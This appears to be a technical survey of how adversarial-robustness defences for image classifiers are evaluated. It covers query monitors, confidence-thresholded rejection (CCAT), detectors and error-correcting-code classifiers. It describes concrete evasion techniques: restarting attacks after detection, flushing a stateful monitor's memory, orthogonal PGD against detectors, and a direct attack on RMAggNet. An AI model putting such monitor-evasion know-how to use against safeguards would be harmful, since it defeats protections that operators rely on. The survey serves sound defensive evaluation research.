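An open-box attack can pass this check and still be weak. Suppose allowed changes could fool a classifier on 90 of 100 images, but an open-box attack succeeds on only 40 of them, and a transfer attack on 15 of those 40. The open-box attack passes the check, but the reported robust accuracy is 60% when the true figure is 10%. Both attacks can be weak, for example, when a defence masks its gradients and the tester uses a poorly matched surrogate.

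It is also a mistake to infer open-box robustness from a failed closed-box attack. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested two CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under Square | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 42.67% | 2.25% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 81.32% | 51.59% |

Square alone would suggest that the adversarially trained network loses about one point under attack. PGD shows that it loses at least 31.

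### Defences that watch the queries

Query attacks send many similar images in a row, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful defence, which can be added without changing the classifier, records past queries and looks for this pattern. When it finds the pattern, it can reject the query, block the user or return a misleading answer.

An adaptive attack called OARS broke the early stateful defences in 2023. The developers of three newer defences, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, then reported that OARS never succeeded against them. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims.

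GWAD looks at how each query differs from the previous one. QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious groups. AdvQDet compares each image with stored summaries of earlier ones and returns its earlier answer when it finds a close match. Ali and colleagues noticed that nobody had tested these three defences against an attacker who starts again after being detected. Such an attacker is realistic because the defences have limited memory and must periodically clear their records, and because one person can open several accounts.

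They used Square, sometimes in a modified form, and a new attack that makes successive queries look less alike. Only the final image had to stay within the budget. These are the best success rates at an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| Defence | Test images | First run | After restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | over 99% | not needed |
| QPA | 200 from ImageNet | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| AdvQDet | 200 from ImageNet | 21.0% | 39.0% |

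GWAD's developers limited the L2 norm of the change to 10% of the image's L2 norm, and most of the successful changes with an L∞ budget of 0.05 exceeded that limit. A budget of 0.01 gives a fairer test, because nearly all of the successful changes stayed within the limit. With that budget, the attack fooled GWAD on 63.8% of images.

AdvQDet did best. Its developers had tested it at a budget of 0.05, so the 39% result contradicts their claim, although with 200 images the margin of error is about 7 points. Ali and colleagues also report 75.5%, but only after raising the budget to 0.09 and restarting 21 times. OARS adapts by learning from queries that go undetected, and it failed because AdvQDet flagged all but three of its queries.

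A detector's false alarms matter as much as its detections, but AdvQDet's developers had not measured its false alarm rate. On a set of German traffic signs, Ali and colleagues found that it mistook 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs for repeats of some other sign. Requiring a closer match reduced this to 72.6%. AdvQDet answers a suspected repeat with the label it gave the earlier image, so an honest user could receive the wrong speed limit. The false alarm rate depends on the data and the detector. Eykholt and colleagues got no false alarms when they ran an older detector, Blacklight, on 117,577 photographs of landmarks.

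Adding random cropping to AdvQDet reduced the attack's success at 0.05 from 39.0% to 21.5%. More queries and other changes to the attack raised its success in a single run against the combined defence from 11% to 17%, so 21.5% is unlikely to be the worst case. None of these defences addresses transfer attacks, which can succeed on the first submission.

### Are hidden parameters a realistic assumption?

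Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers hold defences to an unrealistic standard by giving attackers a private copy of the model and unlimited attempts. A deployed classifier is one part of a system that can log activity, limit queries and call in a person. Their example is an attack on a detector of improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a nurse or doctor has the detector's parameters and knows much of the week's access log. Even 30% of that log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. A member of the IT staff might have this information, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

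Closed-box testing also suits defences that protect only against closed-box attacks. Javeri and colleagues propose one that leaves the classifier unchanged and slightly alters the scores it returns, so that the gradient an attacker estimates points away from the true one. The top label never changes, so accuracy on clean data stays the same. They report large drops in the success of score-based attacks. By design, the defence gives no protection against an attacker who uses only labels or who has the parameters, so an open-box test of the classifier would measure a kind of robustness that they do not claim to improve.

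The usual reply is that parameters do not reliably stay hidden. Eykholt and colleagues themselves describe how a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, exposed source code and passwords that an attacker could have used to get its models. The spam filter at Proofpoint, an email-security company, included its scores in message headers. Researchers sent it many emails, trained a copy of the filter on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that got past the original.

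Suya and colleagues mention a method that needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. They also point out that an attacker needs only a model with similar weaknesses, which may be easier to obtain than a faithful copy. Eykholt and colleagues concede that someone could build a copy from harmless-looking queries and attack it offline, where a monitor would not detect the attack.

Another reply is that, under Kerckhoffs' principle, a monitor, like a classifier, should withstand attackers who know how it works. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that this knowledge is easy to get, but accept that an attacker should suspect some kind of monitoring. When the attacker made no attempt to evade detection, Blacklight detected PGD in 93 of 100 trials on the adversarially trained network and Square in 87. When the attacker mixed in enough ordinary images to push earlier queries out of the monitor's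 memory, the attack succeeded almost every time. These trials probably allowed total changes larger than 8/255, because with no detector PGD eventually fooled the same network in all 100 trials, although it had failed on most images in the accuracy test.

Eykholt and colleagues answer that evasion still takes the attacker time and money, and that a wrong guess about the monitor's memory raises an alarm. Those are good reasons to install a monitor, but its owner also needs to know how well the classifier would perform if the parameters leaked, and only an open-box test can measure that.

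## A classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs

Unlike the query monitors described above, which are separate from the classifier, a classifier can use its own confidence score to decide when to reject an input. Ordinary adversarial training works against this because it teaches the network to be confident about changed images too. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) suspected that this also explains why robustness tends to end at the training budget ε, since a network trained to give confident labels everywhere within ε doesn't learn how to handle inputs just outside it. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the change to the image grows.

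### Training the confidence to fall

In ordinary training, the target for a photograph of a frog is 1 for "frog" and 0 for every other class. CCAT uses this target for clean images. For an image with true label y and an adversarial change δ, the target is

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+\frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\left(1-\min\!\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

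Here K is the number of classes, and onehot(y) is the ordinary target. The exponent ρ sets how fast the target flattens, and Stutz and colleagues used 10. With ten classes, this gives:

| Size of the change | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% of the budget | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% of the budget | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 50% of the budget | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
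| The whole budget | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Half of each training batch is clean and half is attacked, so the network has to stay confident on clean images. The trained network labels an input only if its highest confidence score is at least a fixed threshold τ, and rejects the input otherwise. The hope is that it will also give flat scores to images attacked with larger changes or in other norms, which were not part of training.

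Stutz and colleagues also prove, with a small example, that CCAT can avoid a conflict built into adversarial training. In the example, two inputs with different labels lie exactly ε apart, and one of them makes up 30% of the data. Adversarial training pushes the classifier towards both labels at both points, so the best resulting classifier gets the rarer input wrong, an error of 30%. CCAT favours no label at distance ε, and the best classifier under its loss gets both inputs right. Real images need not contain such pairs, but on CIFAR-10 CCAT had a clean error of 10.1% without any rejection, compared with 16.6% for a network given ordinary adversarial training on the same half-and-half batches.

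### Why raising the loss is the wrong attack

An attacker gains nothing from a wrong label that the classifier then rejects. Suppose there are three classes, the threshold is 0.8, and the attacker can reach either of two changed images:

| | True class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 3.00 | Rejected |
| Second image | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2.30 | Accepted with a wrong label |

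The cross-entropy depends only on the true class's score, so ordinary PGD selects the first image, even though the second is the one that beats the defence. This problem arises even more easily with ten classes. A flat output gives the true class 0.1 and has a loss of 2.30, the same as an output that gives the true class 0.1 and a single wrong class 0.9.

Stutz and colleagues therefore attack the confidence itself:

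$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\;f_k(x+\delta)$$

where f_k is the confidence score for class k. The first image now scores 0.475 and the second 0.88, so the attacker chooses correctly. They call PGD with this objective PGD-Conf, and they use the same objective to make the attacked images for CCAT's training.

### Counting errors when the classifier can decline

Two rejecting classifiers can be compared fairly only if they reject clean images about equally often. Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold using 1,000 held-out clean images and no attacked ones, so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They avoid AUC, a common score that summarises a detector over all possible thresholds, because most of those thresholds would reject too many clean images to be usable.

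They then attack 1,000 other images with seven attacks for each norm. They run PGD on the cross-entropy from 50 random starts, with 200 steps each, and PGD-Conf from 11 starts, with 1,000 steps each. The remaining attacks are closed-box, including Square, which runs for 5,000 steps. For each image, they keep the highest-confidence adversarial example from all attacks and restarts.

The result is the confidence-thresholded robust test error. Write A(x) = 1 if the classifier accepts x, and W(x) = 1 if it accepts x and gives it a wrong label. With x_n for a test image and x̃_n for its attacked version, the error is

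$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_n \max\{W(x_n),\,W(\tilde x_n)\}}{\sum_n \max\{A(x_n),\,A(\tilde x_n)\}}$$

Suppose a classifier accepts 94 of 100 clean images, labelling 90 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and rejects the other 6. The attack makes it accept and mislabel 30 of the 90 and 2 of the 6. The numerator of the error rate is 4 + 30 + 2 = 36. The denominator is 94 + 2 = 96, because the classifier rejects both the clean and attacked versions of the remaining 4 images. The error rate is therefore 36/96, or 37.5%.

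The other 60 images count as successes whether the classifier labels their attacked versions correctly or rejects them, so subtracting this error from 100% does not give an accuracy. The difference is large for CCAT, which had an error of 95.0% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-Conf with the threshold switched off, compared with 61.3% for ordinary adversarial training. The attacker can push almost every image to a wrong label, and nearly all of CCAT's robustness comes from rejecting those images.

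Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object to scoring such rejections without a penalty, because a defence is then not penalised for rejecting slightly changed inputs that it could have labelled correctly. For CCAT on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the budget was 0.03 and the threshold was about 0.6. A network that matched CCAT's target exactly would have a confidence of only 0.41 after an adversarial change of 0.003, less than one step on the 0–255 scale, and would reject the image. Chen and colleagues propose penalising each rejection, with a penalty that never increases as the change gets larger.

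### A flat surface is hard to search

If CCAT's training works, the confidence scores are nearly flat over much of the allowed set, and a flat surface gives PGD little to follow. Stutz and colleagues made three changes to help the attack. It uses momentum, it undoes any step that fails to raise the objective and then shortens the next one (backtracking), and one run starts from the unchanged image. These are the errors on SVHN at an L∞ budget of 0.03, using PGD-Conf alone:

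| Version of PGD-Conf | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum or backtracking, 300 steps | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Both, 200 steps | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| Both, 1,000 steps | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| Both, 2,000 steps | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| Both, 2,000 steps, one random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |

A tester with the right objective but the plain version of the attack would have measured an error of 2.6%, barely above CCAT's clean error of 2.1%. The random start probably fails because it begins on the flat part. The attack draws the size of its starting change uniformly between zero and the full budget, so nine in ten starting changes are larger than 10% of the budget.

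Against CCAT, all seven attacks together raised the error to 39.1%, while the best single run reached only 23.6%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 56.0% and 52.1%. Stutz and colleagues interpret CCAT's wider gap as a sign that it is harder to attack, and it also suggests that the search was incomplete. Different runs kept succeeding on different images, so more runs would probably find more errors, which makes 39.1% less settled than 56.0%.

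### Results by norm and budget

Both networks in the next table were trained only on L∞ changes, at the budgets in the table's first row. L0 is the number of pixels changed. All figures are confidence-thresholded errors, so lower is better. "AT" is ordinary adversarial training on batches in which half the examples are clean.

| Norm | MNIST budget | AT | CCAT | CIFAR-10 budget | AT | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
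| L∞, as in training | 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% | 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, larger | 0.4 | 100.0% | 11.9% | 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 | 3 | 81.5% | 0.3% | 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1 | 18 | 24.6% | 1.8% | 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0 | 15 | 23.9% | 14.8% | 10 | 74.4% | 23.0% |

At the training budget, CCAT is somewhat worse than adversarial training on both datasets. (The paper's text gives 67.9% for CIFAR-10, but that figure is for a looser threshold that rejects up to 2% of correctly classified clean images.) Larger adversarially trained networks did better still on CIFAR-10. With the same option to reject inputs, TRADES had an error of 43.5% and a network released by Mądry's group had 45.1%. CCAT does better than adversarial training against changes it did not train on, except at the larger L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, where both fail on more than nine images in ten.

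The nested-budget check shows that some of that advantage is an artefact of weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives an L2 length of 1.66, so an L2 budget of 2 allows every change that an L∞ budget of 0.03 allows. The L2 error should therefore be at least about as high as the L∞ error. AT's error is 98.4% under L2 and 62.7% under L∞, as expected, but CCAT's is 16 points lower under L2 than under L∞. The denominator of the error can shift a little between the two tests, but not nearly enough to explain this gap, so the L2 attacks must have missed errors that the L∞ attacks found on the same images. CCAT has the same reversal on SVHN, with an error of 39.1% under L∞ and 29.0% under L2.

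On MNIST the problem appears under L1. Changing 15 pixels by the maximum amount produces a perturbation with an L1 norm of at most 15, which is within the L1 budget of 18, yet CCAT's error is 14.8% under L0 and 1.8% under L1. Stutz and colleagues say that step sizes were much harder to tune for L1 and L0.

Carrying over the successful examples would raise CCAT's L2 error on CIFAR-10 to about 68% and its L1 error on MNIST to about 15%. Both are still below AT's errors, so the claim that CCAT generalises better to other norms may well still hold. But on CIFAR-10, its L2 lead over AT would shrink from 46 points to at most 30.

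### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

CCAT needs only one network, whereas many defences add a separate detector that examines each input, or the classifier's internal activity, and rejects what looks adversarial. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of these detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them.

The usual way to attack a classifier paired with a detector is to minimise the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label plus λ times the detector's score, where λ is a weight unrelated to CCAT's λ. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. Suppose λ is 1 and each term is negative when the attacker has fooled the corresponding model. One candidate image scores +0.5 on the classifier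 and −5 on the detector, for a total of −4.5. Another scores −0.5 on both, for a total of −1. The attack favours the first image because its total is lower, even though the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its allowed perturbation to fool the detector far more thoroughly than necessary. Tuning λ may not help, since the best value can change during a single attack.

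At each step, the selective attack follows either the classifier's gradient or the detector's, instead of their sum. It follows the classifier's until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label, then the detector's for as long as that label holds.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, in which case each step undoes the one before. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflict. If a is the direction that helps with the model being attacked at this step and b is the direction that helps with the other, the attacker moves along

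$$u=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

If a = (3, 1) for the classifier and b = (−1, 1) for the detector, then a·b = −2, so moving along a would make the attacker do worse against the detector. The formula gives u = (2, 2). Since u·b = 0, the detector's score does not change, to a first approximation. The attacker makes slightly slower progress against the classifier along u, 8 units instead of 10.

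Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken. Honeypot plants deliberate weaknesses in the classifier and detects attacks that exploit them. DLA trains a second network on the classifier's internal activity. SID compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier given a transformed image, and SPAM detects disturbed statistics between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded when each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of clean images. The first three columns use an L∞ budget of 0.01.

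| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal | Better attack at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% | 100% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| SPAM (ImageNet) | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

Stricter thresholds would not have made the detectors effective. Even with thresholds strict enough to flag half of all clean images, the better attack succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

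Bryniarski's team sent their adversarial images to the makers of Honeypot and DLA, who confirmed that the images got past the real defences. This was a sensible precaution after the faulty copy of SAP. The SPAM result is less direct, because the team replaced that detector's original final stage with a small neural network, so they broke the idea of using those pixel statistics. They also warn against applying their attack blindly to other defences. The DLA row supports this warning, since the simpler selective attack did more than twice as well there.

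Defenders have responded by training for this kind of attack. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector, using images made to get past it. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs the ordinary confidence score with a second, corrected one, and its tests include adaptive attacks.

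### "None of the above"

A network can also be given an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the real ones, so that it can reject them. An ordinary untargeted attack searches for any label other than the true one, so it may well end up in the extra class, which amounts to a rejection. Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, studied how seven attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers fail against an extra class, and adapted each attack accordingly. They conclude that adding the class does not by itself solve the problem of adversarial examples. They have released the adapted attacks, so designers of such defences can run a minimum test without writing their own.

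*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, but *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a benchmark of methods for training classifiers that can abstain, mainly uses AutoAttack, at budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255 in L2. Standard AutoAttack searches for any wrong label, whether or not the classifier is confident in it. It can measure such a classifier's accuracy without rejection, but testing what the classifier rejects under attack also requires an attack like PGD-Conf.

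### A robust detector is a slow robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) challenges many researchers' assumption that detecting an adversarial example must be easier than classifying it correctly. It compares two hypothetical defences on CIFAR-10. Defence A is an ordinary classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs and has a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. An expert would doubt A at once, because the best result then known at 4/255 without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr proves that anyone who has B can build A, so the claim for B deserves the same doubt, even though it sounds less remarkable.

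Under a strict definition, a defence that can reject inputs succeeds on an image only if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every changed version within ε. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a defence that rejects everything fails.

Given a detector that meets this standard at ε, the new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
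2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose x̂ is an attacked version of x, at most ε/2 away, and the detector is robust on x up to ε. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted image, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different image x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so its label must be right too. The new classifier is therefore robust up to ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust up to ε.

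The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Suppose this detector accepts an attacked image at distance ε from x and labels it wrongly. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the attacked image, including the point halfway back to x. That point is ε/2 from x, so the classifier was not robust at x. However, the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

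### Using the proof as a plausibility check

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added up the clean error, the false alarms and the missed attacks, and subtracted the total from 100% to get a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy with rejection. One CIFAR-10 detector had 5% clean error, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks at an L2 budget of 4, which implies at least 56% robust accuracy with rejection. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, but the best known classifier had only 10%. The detector's developers had tested it with an adaptive attack, but the attack was evidently weak.

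Some of the other claims compare as follows:

| Dataset and budget ε | Claimed with rejection, at least | Best known classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 4.2 (LID) | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. None of the papers reported such an advance, and most papers included tests against fixed attacks only.

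The theorem does not show that any of these claims is false, because a slow classifier might be far more robust than any fast one. The classifier it constructs may be too slow to use, since step 2 searches a vast set of images with no efficient method. Tramèr doubts that slowness would help so much, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images, so it seems to lack data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. Diffusion purifiers slightly support his view, as they use a great deal of computation on every image and still did poorly once attackers had good gradients. If somebody did find a way to turn computation into robustness, the check would give much weaker grounds for doubting a detector's claimed robustness.

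The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance by way of a third. The norms used in this field satisfy it, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels covered, does not.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. The best provably robust classifier Tramèr cites had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best provably robust detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. He considers this weaker evidence than it looks, because extra computation can clearly help to prove robustness.

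The same check applies to CCAT. Its error of 68.4% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.03 implies a slow classifier with roughly 30% accuracy at 0.015, which is plausible because ordinary classifiers do much better than that. Its error of 0.3% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 3 is less plausible. Even after allowing for the clean images CCAT rejects, that error implies a classifier with about 98% accuracy at a budget of 1.5, while the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained specifically on L2 attacks kept 71.8% at 2. The two results don't contradict each other, because the budgets differ, but the 0.3% should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

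## Reading the correct, rejected and incorrect rates of a Reed-Muller classifier

Tramèr compared rejecting and correcting classifiers to error-correcting codes. Fentham and colleagues built a classifier that uses such a code directly, the Reed-Muller Aggregation Network (RMAggNet). It can reject an image, as CCAT does, but it can also correct a partly wrong answer and return a label. They published the correct, rejected and incorrect rates for three defences at several settings, so readers can check their conclusions.

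### One bit from each network

RMAggNet gives every class a codeword, a fixed string of 0s and 1s, and trains one network for each position in the string. Each network outputs a 0 or 1 as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether it shows one of five particular digits. The system joins these outputs into a string and picks a class if the string differs from that class's codeword in at most a few positions. Otherwise, it rejects the image.

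A Reed-Muller code, a type of code from the 1950s, guarantees that any two codewords differ in at least d positions. The system can then correct up to t wrong bits without ambiguity, where t is (d − 1)/2 rounded down. For a small example, take codewords of eight bits with d = 4, so that t = 1. Let "frog" be 00001111, "ship" 00110011 and "lorry" 01010101. A photograph of a frog could then lead to any of these results:

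| Bits from the eight networks | Distance to frog | Distance to ship | Distance to lorry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00001111 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Frog |
| 00001011 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Corrected to frog |
| 00000011 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Rejected |
| 00010011 | 3 | 1 | 3 | "Corrected" to ship |

The last row shows that correction makes an attack easier. An attacker who would otherwise have to flip four particular bits to get the label "ship" has to flip only three.

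For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fentham and colleagues used 16 networks, with codewords at least 8 bits apart and up to 3 bits corrected. For EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 47 classes, they used 32 networks, with codewords at least 16 bits apart and up to 7 bits corrected. With 16 networks and no correction, a single flipped bit causes a rejection, but a wrong label requires at least 8 flipped bits. When up to 3 bits are corrected, the system still gives the right label after 3 flips, and a wrong label requires at least 5.

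Error correction also makes the system more likely to label meaningless images instead of rejecting them. If each of the 16 networks output a random bit, the combined output would exactly match one of the ten codewords 0.015% of the time and come within three bits of one 10.6% of the time. On images of random noise, one trained system labelled 0.6% without correction and 48.9% when it corrected up to three bits. The networks' outputs on noise are far from random, so the code's guarantees alone aren't enough to predict how often the system will reject an image.

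### The comparison and the attacks

Fentham and colleagues compared RMAggNet with CCAT and with an ordinary ensemble. The ensemble has as many networks as RMAggNet, but each network chooses among all the classes. The ensemble rejects an image if too few networks agree, and at its strictest setting it rejects any image without a unanimous vote.

They ran PGD in both norms, as an open-box attack on each defence and as a transfer attack from a single surrogate network. On MNIST they also ran the label-only Boundary Attack in L2. They do not report the number of steps, step sizes or number of restarts for PGD.

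Two of the defences needed differentiable stand-ins. RMAggNet turns each network's output into a 0 or a 1, which removes the gradient, so Fentham and colleagues replaced the final step, from bits to label, with a small neural network. They cite BPDA as the model for this, but BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, while their description suggests that they used the stand-in on both passes. For the ensemble, they averaged the networks' logits instead of counting votes. They attacked CCAT without modifying it.

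Their threat model swaps the two norms, describing L2 attacks as spreading small changes over all the input values and L∞ attacks as concentrating on one. This doesn't affect the measurements, since standard attack software made the images, but it could mislead someone choosing which result applies to a particular attacker.

The L∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 are also unusually large: 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, or about 13, 26 and 77 on the 0–255 scale, where the usual budget is 8. Fentham and colleagues acknowledge that images at 0.30 are unrecognisable, so we can learn little about the classifier from a wrong label at that budget. Their L2 budgets for CIFAR-10 start at 0.30, below the usual 0.5.

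### The case for correction

These are the results for open-box L∞ attacks on MNIST. Each cell gives the correct, rejected and incorrect percentages, in that order.

| Defence | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, 3 corrections | 95.7 / 1.5 / 2.8 | 89.1 / 3.6 / 7.3 | 2.1 / 9.0 / 88.9 |
| RMAggNet, no correction | 79.0 / 20.4 / 0.6 | 41.4 / 56.4 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 58.9 / 41.1 |
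| Ensemble, no rejection | 94.8 / 0.0 / 5.2 | 76.9 / 0.0 / 23.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Ensemble, unanimous vote | 85.6 / 12.9 / 1.5 | 50.6 / 39.8 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 5.5 / 94.5 |
| CCAT, threshold 0.30 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 |

Fentham and colleagues conclude that RMAggNet suits systems that can tolerate a few errors. At small budgets it labels most attacked images correctly, so fewer need to go to a person or a slower system. CCAT rejects all of these images, including many that it could have labelled correctly. On the transfer images at 0.05, CCAT rejected every image with a threshold of 0.30, although its top label was right 91.2% of the time with the threshold switched off.

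The RMAggNet paper recommends CCAT against strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.05, RMAggNet mislabelled at least 25.3% of images at every setting, while CCAT mislabelled at most 1.0% at every reported threshold above zero. The paper also describes RMAggNet as more resilient than the ensemble, particularly under open-box attack.

Several of the error rates show that the attacks were not equally good against all three defences. This reading of the tables would be reasonable if they had been.

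### Error rates that are too low

The table compares pairs of incorrect rates. In each row, the attacker in the last column could have done everything the attacker in the middle column did, so the last rate should be at least as high.

| Defence | Incorrect under the more limited attack | Incorrect under the less limited attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ensemble without rejection, L2 3 | 83.4% (transfer) | 48.4% (open-box) |
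| CIFAR-10, RMAggNet without correction, L∞ 0.30 | 50.3% (transfer) | 17.7% (open-box) |
| EMNIST, RMAggNet without correction, open-box L∞ | 5.7% (ε = 0.10) | 0.0% (ε = 0.30) |
| EMNIST, CCAT with threshold 0.30 | 8.1% (unchanged images) | 0.0% (open-box, L∞ 0.05) |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT with threshold 0.70 | 7.5% (unchanged images) | 0.5% (open-box, L∞ 0.05) |

If both tests used the same images, the open-box attack in the first row missed adversarial examples for at least 35% of them. All 16 networks still agreed on the right digit for 50.9% of images after the open-box attack, compared with 8.6% after the transfer attack, so the open-box attack seems to have had little effect on about half of the images. Gradients that round to zero when the networks are very confident would produce this pattern, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm that this was the cause.

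The second row covers RMAggNet. At a budget of 0.30, the open-box attack on it was much weaker than an attack made on a single ordinary network without access to RMAggNet's parameters. The stand-in for RMAggNet's final step was therefore a poor guide for the attack at this budget, and perhaps at smaller ones too.

In the EMNIST test, RMAggNet without correction rejected every image at a budget of 0.30. Its error rate at 0.10 was 5.7%, and a larger budget should not have lowered it. At 0.30, PGD probably flipped so many bits that the resulting string was no longer near any codeword. The error rate also falls with one, two or three corrections, but with four or more it rises with the budget, as it should. Correcting more bits turns more of these scrambled strings into labels.

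A tester can attack RMAggNet more directly, because each network's output v_i is an ordinary number until the system rounds it. Choose a wrong class, and let s_i be +1 where its codeword has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0. The attacker then searches for the change δ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;\kappa-s_i\,(v_i(x+\delta)-0.5)\big)$$

where κ is a small margin, such as 0.1. Each term drops to zero once that network's bit is safely on the chosen side, so the attacker spends no more of the budget on it. With three corrections, the attack can stop when 13 of the 16 bits match. The tester would repeat this for every wrong class and run the real RMAggNet on each result. This attack needs no stand-in, and it aims for an accepted wrong label instead of a high loss.

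Fentham and colleagues base RMAggNet on Verma and Swami's error-correcting-code defence, which also assigns a codeword to each class. Tramèr, Carlini and others broke that earlier defence in 2020, which gives some reason to doubt output codes. Their result does not automatically apply to RMAggNet, which uses separate networks and can reject inputs. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of RMAggNet. *JMA* (2024) tests a new targeted attack on ensembles with one output bit per network, but those networks share their first six convolutional layers, whereas RMAggNet trains each network independently.

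### Zero errors from CCAT

CCAT's incorrect rate of 0% on MNIST comes entirely from rejecting images. This shows robustness only if the attack looked for images that CCAT would label wrongly with high confidence.

Fentham and colleagues say only that many attacks in their software library work on CCAT without modification. The instructions for their public code, *Reed-Muller Aggregation Networks (RMAggNet)*, list PGD in both norms, an L2 attack labelled "cwl2" and the Boundary Attack. They do not list PGD-Conf, the attack that Stutz and colleagues designed to maximise confidence in a wrong label, or specify the loss that PGD uses. PGD probably maximised the ordinary cross-entropy loss. As the example with three classes showed, maximising that loss can lead PGD to choose an image that CCAT rejects over one that it confidently mislabels.

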